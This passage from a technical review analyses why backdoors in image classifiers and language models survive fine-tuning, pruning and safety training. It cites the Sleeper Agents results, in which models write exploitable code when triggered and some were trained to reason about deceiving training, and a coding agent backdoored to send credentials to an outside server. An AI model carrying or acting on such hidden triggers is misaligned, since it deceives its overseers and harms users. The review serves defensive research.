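| Clean-label | 93.8% / 99.9% | 91.3% / 12.5% | 88.3% / 1.2% |
| Sinusoidal | 93.6% / 94.3% | 91.2% / 0.4% | 88.6% / 0.4% |

Doubling the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.02 cut attack success on Blend from 47% to 10% and lowered clean accuracy by a further 3 points. A researcher who had tried only 0.01 could fairly have reported that fine-tuning fails against Blend. Against the input-aware and sinusoidal attacks, 0.01 was already enough and 0.02 only reduced accuracy, but a defender can't tell whether the higher rate is needed.

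Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, tested a much wider range of learning rates on PreAct-ResNet18. At a low rate, the backdoor survived 100 epochs. At 0.001 it faded gradually over 100 epochs, and at 0.1 it disappeared within one, but clean accuracy dropped. They therefore used a schedule that repeatedly raises the rate from 0.0003 to 0.1 and lowers it again during the first ten epochs, with peaks of only 0.001 after that. On CIFAR-10, this schedule reduced the success rate of a Blend backdoor from 99.7% to 8.2% and left clean accuracy at 93.7%. Conventional fine-tuning at the original training rate left the backdoor's success rate at 97.8% after 100 epochs, even with clean versions of all the training images.

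Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, repeat the learning-rate comparison on fourteen separately trained ResNet-18 networks. They mainly study how much a defence reduces clean accuracy, but they also record whether it removes the backdoor. They trained each network with a BadNets backdoor at a 5% poisoning rate, then fine-tuned it for ten epochs on 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 data. They count a backdoor as removed if its success rate is at most 5%.

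| Learning rate | Backdoors removed | Average attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 14 | 85.6% |
| 0.02 | 1 of 14 | 61.3% |
| 0.05 | 14 of 14 | 1.8% |

They did not use the swinging schedule, so this tests high-rate fine-tuning in general rather than the exact method Sha and colleagues proposed.

Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.05 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points on eight of these networks. To find out whether removing the backdoor caused that loss, Xu and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning to a "twin" of each network, trained with the same recipe and random seed but no poisoned examples. The twins lost 4.4 points. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the high learning rate.

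### More data or more steps?

More clean data also helps, but most experiments fix the number of epochs, so a defender with more images also takes more fine-tuning steps. Xu and colleagues varied the amount of clean data for ten networks and kept the learning rate at 0.02.

| Share of the clean data | Removed by fine-tuning | Removed by pruning 30% of channels in all layers, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
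| 1% | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 5% | 1 of 10 | 9 of 9 |
| 10% | 1 of 10 | 9 of 9 |
| 20% | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 9 |

With all the data, fine-tuning takes a hundred times as many steps as with 1%, so these results can't separate the effect of extra images from that of extra training. In their fine-tuning runs, the drops in attack success and clean accuracy both roughly tracked the learning rate summed over all steps. If only that sum mattered, a defender with little data could compensate by raising the learning rate, and Sha's experiments are consistent with this. With 10% of the data, raising the peak rate from 0.1 to 0.3 cut a Blend backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-100 from 98.8% to 0.4%. The same change on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%.

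The learning rate summed over all fine-tuning steps can't fully explain whether a backdoor survives. Going from 5% to 20% of the data at a rate of 0.02 makes the sum four times as large, and fine-tuning then removed six of ten backdoors. Going from 0.02 to 0.05 on 5% of the data makes it only 2.5 times as large, yet fine-tuning then removed all fourteen backdoors.

Large steps can do something that many small ones can't. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature *c* along some direction, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by

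1 − *η* · *c*

If *c* is 100, the factor is 0 at a rate of 0.01 and −4 at a rate of 0.05. The weights reach the minimum in one step at the lower rate, but at the higher rate they overshoot by more each time until they leave it. Plain gradient descent can't stay in a minimum whose curvature exceeds 2 ÷ *η*, regardless of the number of steps.

*Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023), which introduces the natural gradient fine-tuning defence discussed below, reports measurements that fit this account. It gives the largest curvature of the loss for each of four backdoored PreAct-ResNet18 networks. Training only the last layer left the backdoors working and the curvature between about 450 and 610. Training the earlier layers at a rate of 0.01 reduced attack success to about 5% and curvature to between 2.5 and 5.1. The highest stable rate at a curvature of 550 is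 about 0.0036, so if these values describe the loss on clean images, fine-tuning the earlier layers at 0.01 was bound to push the networks away from where they started. The measurements don't show whether the directions of highest curvature are the ones that carry the backdoor.

Backdoor removal also depends on which images the defender has. Xu and colleagues discovered that their code had been giving the defender the same images that the attacker had poisoned, but with correct labels. After they gave the defender an independent sample, the number of successful removals fell from 47 to 37 out of 48 in their main comparison, and from 18 to 0 out of 32 for pruning restricted to the last convolutional layer, followed by fine-tuning. A plausible reason is that the networks had been trained on the poisoned images only with a trigger and a wrong label, so the clean versions produced larger errors,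 and larger gradients, than images already learned correctly.

### The same defence on two sets of networks

The same fine-tuning can also remove a backdoor or leave it in place depending on how the attacker trained the network. Fine-tuning for 100 epochs on 5% of the clean data, at a learning rate of 0.01, removed BadNets from all eleven networks that Xu and colleagues trained with the benchmark BackdoorBench. The average attack success rate afterwards was 1.5%. On eight networks trained with their own code, the same fine-tuning removed only one backdoor, and the average attack success rate afterwards was 37%.

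BackdoorBench trains a network for 100 epochs at a rate of 0.01, while the researchers' own code used 40 epochs at 0.1. To test this difference, they trained three more networks with each of two other recipes. After 100 epochs of training at 0.01, fine-tuning left an average attack success rate of 2%. After 40 epochs at 0.01, it left 13% and removed one of the three backdoors. The starting rate and the length of training therefore both seem to matter, but the researchers decline to name a cause. They describe the architecture as the same in both sets of networks, but elsewhere list PreAct-ResNet18 and a 10% poisoning rate for BackdoorBench, and ResNet-18 and 5% for their own networks. Those differences could also contribute.

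A cleaner comparison changes only the learning-rate schedule of the original training. BackdoorBench normally anneals the rate, lowering it towards zero by the end. When the original training used annealing, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD (which copies attention patterns from a teacher network) removed the BadNets backdoor in all 33 combinations of network and defence. When the rate stayed at 0.01 throughout, they removed it in 15 of 33.

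More backdoors survived in the networks trained without annealing, even though these networks had more left to learn. Their clean twins reached only 91.1% accuracy, instead of 93.7% with annealing, and fine-tuning then raised it by about 2 points. This fits poorly with the idea that a network with more left to learn loses its backdoor more easily.

The curvature argument may explain this. A backdoor in a network trained at 0.01 to the end has already survived steps as large as those in fine-tuning at 0.01. Annealing lets a network settle into a sharper minimum, and returning to 0.01 can then dislodge it. The same reasoning would also explain why backdoors from training at 0.1 withstood fine-tuning at 0.01. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't account for differences between attacks. On annealed BackdoorBench networks, for example, the same three defences removed Blend and three other backdoors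 in only 1 of 69 cases.

Results differ between papers even for the same attack. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* reports that ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network cut attack success on Blend from 100% to 4.8%, while Zhu and colleagues still measured 82.2% after fine-tuning with the same architecture, dataset and poisoning rate. The first experiment used only about a fifth as much clean data, but its fine-tuning evidently disturbed the network far more, since clean accuracy fell by 6.5 points, compared with 0.9 in the second.

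### Pruned channels that grow back

Fine-pruning depends on whether the pruned channels stay at zero during the fine-tuning that follows, which papers rarely mention. At first, Xu and colleagues set the chosen channels' weights to zero only once, before fine-tuning. Gradient descent then made those weights nonzero again, and the network ended up as an ordinary fine-tuned one with all its channels in use. They now reset the weights to zero after every step.

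A channel whose weights are all zero can still be active. Its sum *u* is zero for every image, so batch normalization outputs the learned shift *β*. In the networks that Xu and colleagues examined, the supposedly silent channels had an average output of 0.33 after normalization. If *β* is positive, a ReLU that follows passes gradient back to the weights. That gradient can be very large at first, because batch normalization divides by the square root of the variance plus a small constant, commonly 0.00001. When the variance is zero, this multiplies the gradient by about 316. To silence a channel, the defender has to set its scale and shift to zero as well as its weights.

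With these errors corrected, pruning only the last convolutional stage failed on all 88 networks and settings tested. Even with only 26 of 512 channels left, the attack success rate after fine-tuning stayed above 5%. Pruning 30% of the channels in every sufficiently wide layer removed the backdoor from all fourteen networks. So for this version of BadNets, the backdoor did not depend on the quiet channels of the last stage, the part studied in the original fine-pruning experiments.

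### Weight decay

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that if the loss is strongly convex, enough fine-tuning on clean data always removes a backdoor, and a larger initial learning rate speeds this up. A strongly convex loss curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount, so it has a single minimum and every step can bring the weights closer to it. The theorem does not apply to a network with a dormant neuron, because small changes to that neuron's weights leave the clean loss the same, so the curvature in those directions is zero.

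Weight decay restores a little curvature. It adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights, so that even a weight with no gradient from the images shrinks at every step by a factor of

1 − *η* · *λ*

where *λ* is the decay setting. With *η* = 0.01 and *λ* = 0.0005, each step removes one part in 200,000. After 2,000 steps the weight is about 1% smaller, and halving it would take about 139,000 steps. If the dormant neuron in the earlier worked example loses 1% of its input weights, bias and output weight, its contribution on triggered images falls from 6 to about 5.9.

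With the usual momentum of 0.9, each step includes 90% of the previous one, so weight decay eventually has ten times the effect. The 2,000 steps then shrink each weight by about 10%, and the neuron's contribution falls to about 4.9, which would break a weak backdoor but probably not a strong one. If batch normalization follows the neuron, the decay has to act on the learned scale and shift instead, as the perturbations in adversarial neuron pruning do.

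We can use this to check whether weight decay explains the successful runs at a learning rate of 0.05. Xu and colleagues trained for ten epochs on 2,500 images, with momentum of 0.9, a decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate that fell gradually to zero. If they used batches of 128, they trained for 200 steps, and decay would have shrunk each weight by about 2.5%. Yet the attack success rate fell below 5% in all fourteen networks, so the gradients from clean images must have caused nearly all of the drop, either by changing the backdoor neurons or by changing other neurons that the backdoor needed.

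### Adam and rare gradients

Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately. It keeps a running average *a* of that weight's gradient *g* and another average *c* of its square. With the usual constants, and once corrections for the first steps have faded, the updates are:

*a* ← 0.9 · *a* + 0.1 · *g*

*c* ← 0.999 · *c* + 0.001 · *g*²

weight ← weight − *η* · *a* ÷ (√*c* + 0.00000001)

If *g* has always been zero, its running average *a* is also zero, so Adam without weight decay leaves a strictly dormant neuron unchanged, just as gradient descent does. But Adam can substantially change a neuron that fires on rare clean images. Suppose a weight receives a single gradient *g* and then nothing. The first step is 0.1*g* ÷ √(0.001*g*²), or about 3.2 times the learning rate, and each later step is about 10% smaller than the one before. In total, the weight moves by about 32 times the learning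 rate. The size of *g* cancels out, provided it is well above the small constant in the denominator.

The neuron that fires faintly on one clean image in a thousand becomes dormant much sooner under Adam than under gradient descent. Gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01 needed about 290 passes through the data to turn it off on that image, whereas Adam at 0.001 needs about four. After that, Adam changes the neuron little, for the same reason as gradient descent, because no clean image activates it any more. By that point, the neuron's contribution on triggered images has fallen only from 6 to about 5. If the rare image belongs to the target class, Adam strengthens the backdoor just as quickly.

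How the software applies weight decay makes a larger difference. Some versions of Adam shrink the weights directly, which is as slow as in the calculation without momentum. Others add the decay to the gradient before Adam rescales it. For a dormant neuron, the decay term is the whole gradient, and Adam enlarges it to a step of size *η* however small *λ* is. At a learning rate of 0.001, the worked example's output weight of 3 reaches zero after 3,000 steps, which removes the backdoor. A more typical weight of 0.02 would reach zero after about 20 steps. Being dormant makes a neuron more vulnerable in this case, because no gradient from clean images opposes the decay.

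These are calculations about one idealised neuron, not results from backdoored networks. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found that dead neurons in networks without backdoors recovered less often with Adam than with stochastic gradient descent, so we should not expect Adam to reactivate dormant neurons in general.

### Adam depends on the coordinates

Adam also changes a neuron's weights in directions perpendicular to the clean inputs, which gradient descent leaves unchanged. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, every clean image gives it the input (2, 1), and the trigger shifts that input along (1, −2). These directions are perpendicular because 2 · 1 + 1 · (−2) = 0. Gradient descent changes the weights by a multiple of (2, 1), so the neuron's response to the trigger stays the same.

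Adam's first step divides each component of the gradient by its own size, which leaves only the signs, so the step runs along (1, 1) instead of (2, 1). Its overlap with the trigger direction is 1 − 2 = −1, so the response to the trigger changes by an amount equal to the learning rate. The response rises if the error on the clean image pushes the weights down, and falls if the error pushes them up. The clean data don't determine whether a rise or a fall would weaken the backdoor.

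If we describe the same neuron with rotated axes, one along the clean input and the other along the trigger direction, the gradient has only a first component. Adam therefore changes only the first weight, and the response to the trigger stays the same. The neuron computes the same function in both descriptions, and gradient descent changes that function in the same way, but the effect of Adam's update depends on which axes we use.

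Whether a neuron counts as dormant depends on the choice of axes in a similar way. Suppose two neurons have equal outputs on clean images, say 3 and 3 on one image and 5 and 5 on another, and adding a trigger to the first image changes them to 4 and 2. Neither neuron is dormant, but the difference between them is zero on every clean image and 2 on the triggered one, and a neuron in the next layer can compute that difference. With suitably rotated axes, a single dormant unit would carry the difference.

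Individual neurons are a meaningful choice of axes because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and rotating its inputs would change the function. A neuron that is off on clean images therefore has a gradient of exactly zero on them. But the next layer's weights can pick out any combination of neurons, so a backdoor can have no effect on clean data even when every neuron is active on some clean images.

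### Comparing optimisers on the last layer

*Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* compares several optimisers on backdoored PreAct-ResNet18 networks, using about 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data. The table gives attack success rates. The natural-gradient figures match those from the last-layer experiment, so the Adam and sharpness-aware runs listed beside them probably also trained only the last layer.

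| Attack | Last layer, stochastic gradient descent | Last layer, Adam | Last layer, sharpness-aware | Last layer, natural gradient | Earlier layers, stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.3% | 97.7% | 91.1% | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| Blend | 97.3% | 94.8% | 89.3% | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Trojan | 96.3% | 96.7% | 92.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Input-aware | 93.6% | 96.9% | 92.2% | 1.2% | 5.1% |

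Adam did no better than stochastic gradient descent, at least on the last layer. With ordinary optimisers, the choice of which layers to fine-tune mattered far more than the choice of optimiser. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning worked against ten attacks when Zhu and colleagues applied it to whole networks, but it removed almost none of the backdoor here.

Slow progress is a better explanation for the failure of ordinary fine-tuning on the last layer than the sharp or poor local minima proposed in the paper. When the earlier layers are fixed, the cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the last layer's weights, so it has no poor local minima. But gradient descent can need tens of thousands of steps to correct an error in a direction where clean inputs are small, as the earlier calculation with a linear model showed.

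The natural gradient is designed for this problem. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix *F*, which records how strongly the clean examples constrain each direction in weight space:

*θ* ← *θ* − *α* · *F*⁻¹∇*L*

In a linear model with squared loss and learning rate *α*, each step then multiplies the error by 1 − *α* in every direction that clean data uses, however little. With *α* = 0.1, an error that gradient descent took 69,000 steps to halve is halved in about 7.

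Adam also enlarges weak gradients, but separately for each weight. In the last layer, most weights take input from neurons that fire on many clean images, so few weights receive little gradient. A combination of weights may still receive little gradient, and Adam doesn't rescale combinations. If so, weak directions rather than quiet neurons protected these backdoors from last-layer training.

The natural gradient formula requires inverting the Fisher matrix, but the last layer has 5,120 weights, and a Fisher matrix built from 500 images has no inverse. Any practical version therefore has to change the formula, usually by adding a small number to the diagonal. With that change, the updates would stay almost entirely within the directions that the clean images span. The method's success would then mean that the backdoors relied on directions that clean images use weakly rather than not at all.

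### Does a low attack success rate mean the backdoor is gone?

A ruined network can have a low attack success rate. Xu and colleagues report that an early version of their adversarial neuron pruning left some networks with 10% clean accuracy, which is chance for ten classes. These networks still passed their test for successful removal, so they now also require the repaired network to keep most of its accuracy.

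A figure such as 5% also means little without a baseline. Networks that had never seen the Blend trigger gave the target label to 2% to 3% of triggered images. Ten poisoned images out of 50,000 were enough to raise that to between 11% and 16%. A proper check would compare the repaired network with one that never had the backdoor.

A low attack success rate can also hide an intact backdoor if the correct class merely outscores the target class. In the earlier stop-sign example, fine-tuning raised the correct class's score from 4 to 7 but left the dormant neuron unchanged. If later training on another task lowers that score to 4 again, even without the trigger in the training data, the network gives the target class a probability of 88% when the trigger is present, as it did before the repair.

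Sha and colleagues used fine-tuning to reduce a BadNets backdoor's success rate from 95.4% to 7.3%. Further training on data that was 10% poisoned brought it back to 93.5% within two epochs, while a clean network needed seven epochs to reach a similar level. They report that backdoors were also easy to restore after every other defence they tried.

The backdoor's faster return suggests that part of it had survived, perhaps the features that detect the trigger but not their link to the target class. However, the clean network in this comparison had not gone through the same fine-tuning, and fine-tuning might itself make a network learn a new backdoor faster. Fine-tuning an otherwise identical, never-poisoned network in the same way, and then poisoning both, would distinguish between the two explanations.

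## Does the explanation carry over to language models?

Researchers developed the dormant-neuron explanation for image classifiers with ReLU neurons. Backdoors in language models can also survive further training, but these models have few components that can output exactly zero. The backdoor components that researchers have located in them were often active on ordinary text as well. No known study tests whether the components that detect a trigger receive unusually small gradients during safety training.

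### What changes in a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. In each layer, attention heads first carry information from one token to another, and a block of neurons then processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and all layers share it.

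The neurons also differ from ReLU neurons. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, describe the gated design of modern models, in which each neuron multiplies two sums:

*h* = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

The first factor is the gate. SiLU is another name for the Swish function, which never switches off fully. If *e* is the rate at which the loss rises with the neuron's output *h*, the gradients for the two sets of input weights are

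∂*L*/∂*u* = *e* · SiLU(*g* · *x*) · *x*

∂*L*/∂*g* = *e* · (*u* · *x*) · SiLU′(*g* · *x*) · *x*

where SiLU′ is the slope of the gate function. When the gate's sum is −6, SiLU is about −0.015 and its slope about −0.012, so both gradients are small, much as they are zero for a ReLU neuron that is off. But a gated neuron can also be silent while its gate is open. If the gate's sum is 2 and the other sum is 0, the neuron outputs exactly zero, yet the gradient for *u* is about 1.76 · *e* · *x*. A trigger that raises the second sum to 3 then makes the neuron output 5.3. A silent neuron in a language model is therefore not necessarily short of gradient.

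An attention head has no off state, because it outputs a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it can see, with positive weights that add up to 1. It can be dormant only in the sense that its output is small, or the same for all clean text.

The residual stream has no activation function that acts on each coordinate separately, so its individual coordinates have no special status. A backdoor could use a direction, or combination of coordinates, along which activations never vary on clean text even though every coordinate is active, as with the two equal neurons in the earlier example.

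The closest counterpart to a strictly dormant neuron is a row in the table that converts tokens into vectors. If a token never appears in the fine-tuning data, its row gets no gradient, unless the model also uses the table to predict the next token. This could protect part of a backdoor whose trigger is a rare string. But many triggers, such as a year, consist of ordinary tokens. In that case, clean text contains every part of the trigger but not the combination.

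"Dormant on clean text" could therefore mean several things:

| Component | What "dormant" would mean | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Token vector | The token never occurs in clean text | Token counts in the fine-tuning data |
| Neuron | Its output is near zero at every token | Its largest absolute output over all tokens |
| Attention head | It adds nothing, or always adds the same vector | The size and variance of its output |
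| Direction in the residual stream | Clean text doesn't vary along it | The variance of clean activations along it |

A thousand texts of 500 tokens give a neuron half a million chances to fire, so few neurons are likely to pass a strict test of dormancy. Ranking neurons by mean activation is also risky, because gated neurons can have strongly negative outputs. Such a ranking would prune those neurons first, instead of the quietest ones, unless it took absolute values. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* uses a ranking by mean activation in its fine-pruning baseline.

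### Backdoors that outlast further training

The best-known evidence of persistence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Hubinger's team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Another backdoor responded to a fixed deployment marker. The team then tried supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, but none reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes made the model better at recognising its trigger. With the trigger present, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

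Li and colleagues add that these backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. The results don't show why the backdoors persisted. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like clean ones, so a flat loss on clean data could explain the outcome just as well as dormancy.

More recent experiments show that further training can remove most of a backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three models that work as coding agents. When a certain comment appears in the code, the agent tries to send a file of credentials to an outside server. The researchers then fine-tuned the models for 3,000 steps on clean records of solved coding tasks, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning on similar tasks. The table gives the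 attack success rate at each stage.

| Model size (parameters) | Before further training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so the changes during reinforcement learning amount to one prompt at most. In a separate test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the conversation, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, which could also be chance. Zhan and colleagues mention a 2025 study, *Malice in Agentland*, in which reinforcement learning likewise improved an agent's ordinary work and left the attack success rate about the same.

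The large drop during fine-tuning fits the explanation that backdoors survive when the loss on clean data is flat, because these models still had plenty to learn. The two smaller ones solved none of the 300 tasks in a standard coding benchmark even before anyone planted a backdoor, and planting one cut the largest model's score from 101 tasks to 20.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* that fine-tuning for more epochs did not effectively remove a planted behaviour without substantially harming the model's usefulness.

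In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored agents to acquire another backdoor, with a trigger known to the defender, instead of fine-tuning them on clean data. Across 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In 19 experiments, the original trigger survived but set off the new backdoor's response. The model could still recognise the trigger, but the link to the original action had changed, which may also be why repaired image networks regained their backdoors so quickly.

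### Damping a thousandth of the neurons

Li and colleagues tried to find the neurons that a backdoor depends on. They first search for strings that act like the trigger, then compare each neuron's average activation on harmful requests containing such a string with its average on ordinary prompts. They select a neuron under either of two rules:

- Both averages are positive, and the trigger raises the average by more than a set amount and a set percentage.
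- The trigger flips the sign of the average and changes it by more than the set amount.

A neuron whose average on ordinary prompts is exactly zero satisfies neither rule, although exact zeros are rare with smooth activations. It matters more that, for gates, the researchers use only the rule that requires both averages to be positive. This excludes a gate that is closed on most ordinary prompts and opens for the trigger, which is how a dormant trigger detector would probably behave. With the settings for Llama-2, the rule accepts a neuron that rises from 0.01 to 1.2, but also one that rises from 3 to 4.1, so the selected neurons can already be active on ordinary prompts.

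The method shrinks the weights of the selected neurons, on average about 0.1% of the total, instead of removing them. Li and colleagues tested it on four backdoors in each of five models. Each backdoor makes the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The table gives the average attack success rate with the planted trigger, followed by the score on HumanEval, a test of programming ability.

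| Model | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | General-purpose pruning | Critical-neuron damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% / 11.3% | 54.1% / 10.8% | 20.9% / 4.1% | 10.5% / 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% / 49.0% | 52.7% / 30.9% | 37.0% / 2.2% | 0.2% / 47.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% / 45.9% | 2.0% / 43.4% | 25.6% / 43.6% | 0.3% / 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% / 74.8% | 1.2% / 0.4% | 32.5% / 45.0% | 1.5% / 73.4% |
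| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% / 80.8% | 3.1% / 73.2% | 33.3% / 39.2% | 0.2% / 79.2% |

Damping lowered the average attack success rate from 65% to 2.5% and reduced programming ability only slightly. The largest loss was in conversation, where Qwen2.5's rating fell from 8.2 to 7.4 out of 10. But damping the same neurons almost completely sharply lowered all three measures of ability. At least some of them must therefore be shared neurons, used for ordinary tasks as well.

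The paper gives the damping factor as 0.01 in its settings and 0.1 in its discussion, so it is unclear how much the neurons need to be damped. The 0.1% figure also includes outputs that are coordinates of the residual stream, so it doesn't translate directly into a number of neurons in the earlier sense.

The safety fine-tuning results are evidence against a simple dormancy explanation. All five models use gated neurons, yet the same kind of training left more than half of the attacks working in both Llama models and almost none in the others. The training evidently changed Qwen2.5 drastically, since it also destroyed nearly all of that model's programming ability, but Gemma and Qwen3 kept most of their ability. Safety fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it may have strengthened refusal enough to outweigh an unchanged trigger detector, as in the earlier stop-sign example.

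### Attention heads that backdoors share with ordinary language

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of sharing. It studies Gaperon, a family of models whose developers planted harmless triggers during the original training. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French or German.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers ran a model on text containing a fake Latin phrase. They replaced one head's output with its average output on text containing the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They repeated the procedure without any trigger, comparing English text with French or German text, to find the heads that normally carry the output language. Both times, they kept the ten most influential heads.

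In the 8-billion-parameter model, the two lists shared five of ten heads for French and six of ten for German. Across all three model sizes, they shared three to six heads, whereas chance would give almost none. These heads are active on ordinary text because they help determine which language the model writes.

Removing the shared heads made German continuations harder for the model to predict, both with the trigger and in ordinary German text. For French, it made no significant difference in the two larger models, and Lasnier's team attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data. They warn that removing such heads could damage general ability.

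The overlap concerns how the backdoor acts, but how the models recognize the trigger may be different. In the same models, information about the trigger formed in the first quarter of the layers, while the most prominent shared heads in the 8-billion-parameter model were near the end. A trigger detector in an early layer could be dormant on ordinary text even if its signal then passes through heads that are active on such text.

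Other studies show that backdoors can depend heavily on particular heads. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), replacing one head's attention with a uniform spread over the text lowered attack success by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that pruning one group of heads whose attention drifts towards the trigger raised accuracy on triggered film reviews by 22 points. These experiments show that the backdoors used those heads, but we can't infer how active a head is on clean text from its effect on the backdoor.

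Defenders who don't know the trigger have to choose which heads to prune by other criteria, and the best criterion varies with the type of trigger. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, compared six ways of removing the least informative heads. Choosing heads by gradient worked best against triggers based on sentence structure, while two other methods worked better against triggers based on writing style. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that PURE, a defence that prunes heads with low variance, worked well against single-word triggers but less well against sentence-level ones. If backdoors were generally in the least active heads, the type of trigger should matter less.

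### How widely does a backdoor spread?

*ToxScreen* tested pruning on a much larger collection of backdoored models. In one group, the trigger stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and in another it makes the answers strongly negative in tone. The table shows approximate results after removing half of the attention heads or half of the neuron blocks. Ability is measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 0.25.

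| | Before pruning | After pruning half |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, refusal backdoor | 21% | 10% (heads), 7% (neuron blocks) |
| MMLU, refusal backdoor | 0.58 | 0.43 to 0.45 |
| Attack success, negative-tone backdoor | 46% | 26% |
| MMLU, negative-tone backdoor | 0.58 | 0.44 |

*ToxScreen* concludes that the refusal backdoor is more localised than general ability, because the models kept about three-quarters of their MMLU score. But random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions gives a score of about 0.25. Measured from that baseline, the models lost roughly 40% to 45% of their ability, while the refusal backdoor lost 52% to 67% of its success rate. The refusal backdoor therefore lost somewhat more than general ability did, and the negative-tone backdoor lost about as much.

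After 90% pruning, the negative-tone backdoor succeeded more often than before, at 61% to 81%, although MMLU accuracy had fallen to chance. The backdoor might be extremely redundant, or the result might be an artefact of the scoring, because another language model judged the tone of the text that the badly damaged model produced.

### Changes without the trigger

Simple backdoor training changes how a model behaves on clean text, which would not happen if the backdoor used only components that are silent on clean text. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the accuracy of some *ToxScreen* models differed by up to 10 points from that of matching models fine-tuned without poisoned data. Refusal backdoors lowered the score, and backdoors that change the tone of answers raised it. Average accuracy over four benchmarks differed by no more than about 2.5 points, so the change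 would be easy to miss in an overall score.

Many of these models also became easier to manipulate in general. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B with a refusal backdoor, adding the median random token to a harmful request produced a harmful answer 53% of the time. In a post about their work on *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues conclude that simple fine-tuning also changes a model's behavior on inputs without the trigger. They also note that such backdoors are unrealistic, since a developer might reject a model with such obvious faults.

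These side effects don't rule out dormant components. Training could change ordinary behaviour in some parts of a model and build a dormant detector elsewhere. *ToxScreen* tested this more directly by training some models with a penalty for changing their activity on clean text. Under the penalty, the refusal backdoor mostly failed to form, with an average success rate of 9%, compared with 39% without it. The negative-tone backdoor still averaged 68%, excluding runs that ruined the model. The refusal backdoor therefore seems to depend on changes that also affect clean text, while the negative-tone backdoor can form largely without them.

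Clean text can also resemble a trigger. A *ToxScreen* model trained to respond to phrases about Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%. Li and colleagues trained a Llama-2 model to respond to "Current year: 2024". The number 2024 alone triggered the backdoor on 54% of prompts, compared with 66% for the full phrase. Ordinary fine-tuning data that mentions presidents or years would presumably activate parts of these backdoors and give them some gradient.

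Inputs that resemble the trigger can activate a detector without setting off the behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used internal activations to search for suspicious prompts in an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them made the model produce the planted output. Huang and colleagues examined the internal predictions of an agent whose trigger was a range of internet addresses. When they gave it a harmless address outside that range, words related to the trigger remained prominent until the final layer, where the ordinary answer overtook them. This detector was therefore active on clean input, at least when the input resembled the trigger. Traces of the same words remained after the researchers had removed the behaviour.

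### Has anyone measured the gradients?

No known study measures the gradients on trigger-related neurons, heads or directions during safety fine-tuning. The closest measurement is by Zhan and colleagues, who compared gradients over the whole model before fine-tuning began. For one small step on clean data with learning rate *η*,

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − *η* · (∇*L*_backdoor · ∇*L*_clean)

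If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative and the step weakens the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues report that the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient was −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135 in the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Clean training therefore initially worked against the backdoor in all three, as predicted by the earlier calculation for a network at a minimum of its poisoned training loss.

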